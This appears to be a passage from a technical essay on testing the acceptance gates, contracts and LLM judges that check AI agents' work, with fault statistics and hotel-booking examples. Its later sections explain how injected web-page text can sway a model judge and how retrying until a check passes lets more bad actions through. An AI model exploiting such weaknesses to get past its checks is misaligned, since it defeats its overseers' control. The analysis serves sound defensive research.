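To test their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues took work that a gate had accepted, damaged it in a known way, and ran the gate again. In 57 of the 69 loops in their catalogue, they found 47 faults in gates that had already passed review. They describe all 47 as vacuity, but by their own breakdown, the gate accepted bad work in 34 cases, 14 of them after a partial repair. In another 11, the gate reported that it couldn't judge work it should have rejected, and in the remaining two it rejected good work.

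Simple programs damaged the work by emptying files or filling them with meaningless text. Five AI agents made subtler changes after reading what each loop was for, without seeing its gate. One agent kept a required heading in a confidentiality agreement but negated the obligation beneath it. After the repairs, the gates accepted none of the 209 damaged pieces of work.

That result only showed that the gates could now catch the kinds of damage used to repair them. Bhardwaj and colleagues then left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage, which kept a document's structure but removed its content. For example, a data processing agreement could have all the required headings but no text under them. The gates accepted 14 of 60 such documents, or 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 35%. In three of the 14 cases, the researchers had already fixed the same fault in a similar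 gate.

The gates at first accepted 21 of the 67 pieces of new damage. The researchers checked all 21 and excluded seven as harmless because the work still met its requirement. For instance, one loop forbids fixed pauses in test code, and deleting the code removes the pauses.

The 23.3% figure applies to one team's gates and one kind of damage, so it isn't an estimate for other software. The method also can't measure self-attestation, because it damages only the work, not the program that reads it. But the jump from zero is good evidence that checks need testing with defects that nobody used to improve them.

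Authors may also fail to notice when their own checks are too strict. Before building these tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues had found six faults by hand. The documentation described three of the four cases where a gate was too lenient, but neither of the two where it was too strict. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that an author who had thought of a legitimate input would not have written a check that rejects it.

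### Conditions that code cannot decide

Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a suitable hotel. Code can test the price, the dates and the distance from a meeting, but no database field records whether a hotel is suitable. People writing conditions often replace such a word with something code can measure. For example, one gate in the bounded-loop catalogue counts prose as readable if its sentences average at most 25 words, so a page of short, meaningless sentences would pass.

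In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, contracts accept a class of outcomes instead of one correct answer. For the hotel task, a contract could accept any hotel that meets the stated limits and suits the purpose of the trip, a question about what the customer needs, or a report that the agent lacks the information to choose. Code tests what it can, and a language model grades the rest against written criteria. The result passes only if both parts pass. If the grader can't reach a conclusion, the result fails under a safety rule, while under a quality rule it is left out of the score and reported separately.

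The contract also distinguishes missing evidence from a negative answer. If the customer uses a wheelchair and the hotel's accessibility record won't load, the agent must not conclude that the hotel has or lacks a step-free entrance. It must say what is missing or pass the decision to a person. In a small demonstration without a language model, ordinary code treated a data centre's missing capacity record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence.

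A business owner and an engineer share responsibility for the wording. The owner, with help from experts in the field, approves what the agent should do, and the engineer helps specify the evidence it needs. At least two experts independently label a sample of real cases before anyone relies on the labels. If they keep disagreeing, for example about which hotels are suitable, the rule is probably ambiguous and goes back for review. Software that tunes the agent must never change the scoring criteria.

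The method tests each case three to five times and counts it as a success only if every trial passes. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would pass all five of five independent trials only 77% of the time. Safety rules must hold in every trial, but passing so few trials is still weak evidence of safety.

No experiment yet shows that the method makes agents more reliable. Its second demonstration, on moderating product reviews, uses invented figures to explain the procedure.

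### Combining a model judge with a code check

Requiring a model judge to also approve actions that pass a code check can't increase the number of bad actions accepted from a given set, because the judge can only remove actions the code check would have accepted. It may also remove good ones.

Suppose the code check is run on 1,000 unsuitable hotel bookings and 1,000 suitable ones. It accepts 100 of the unsuitable bookings and rejects 20 of the suitable ones. A judge then reviews everything the code accepted, and rejects 70 of the 100 unsuitable bookings and 49 of the 980 suitable ones. Together they accept 30 unsuitable bookings instead of 100, but reject 69 suitable ones instead of 20. If approval by either were enough, they would accept more unsuitable bookings and reject fewer suitable ones than the code alone, and anyone who could persuade the judge could bypass the code.

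Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for any judge, however poor, and conclude that an attacker gains nothing important by persuading it. That is true of a single verdict but not of a harness that retries until a proposal passes. In the earlier retry example, half of the proposals are good and the code passes 2% of the bad ones, so about 2% of the bookings that go through are bad. An added judge might reject 60% of good proposals but approve every bad one that passes the code, perhaps because a hotel's web page contains text written to persuade it. The share of bad bookings then rises to 4.8%, because each wrongly rejected good proposal gives the agent another chance to submit a bad one that passes. With retries, a judge helps only if it rejects a larger share of the bad proposals that reach it than of the good ones. It is safer to send the judge's rejections to a person.

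### Testing inferred conditions before enforcing them

The Contract2Tool experiment measured whether agents finish tasks when inferred contracts select their tools. An experiment on enforcement would have to count the calls that contracts wrongly block or wrongly allow, using real tools whose owners can say which calls are legitimate.

The owners would write reference contracts without seeing the inferred ones. The software would infer its contracts from documentation and from logs that include rejected calls, and the researchers would then freeze those contracts. One group would supply legitimate requests, including unusual ones, and another would supply kinds of bad calls that nobody had used to develop the system. As with clean sessions, showing that each error rate is below 1% would take about 300 legitimate calls, none wrongly blocked, and about 300 bad calls, all blocked. The researchers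 should repeat the test after the tools change, and compare the time owners spend correcting inferred contracts with the time they spend writing their own.

The acceptable error rate depends on the tool. If a condition wrongly blocks a search, the agent has to try again, so a team could enforce an inferred condition on a search tool fairly early. A missing condition on `issue_refund` costs the shop money, and a condition that is too strict denies customers money they are owed. If owners can correct an inferred contract in minutes and the result works as well as one they write themselves, inference would be worth using for drafts, even if the drafts are too unreliable to enforce uncorrected. If owners keep overlooking the conditions the software left out, the shop would do better to start from the refunds it must never pay and write the conditions that block them by hand.
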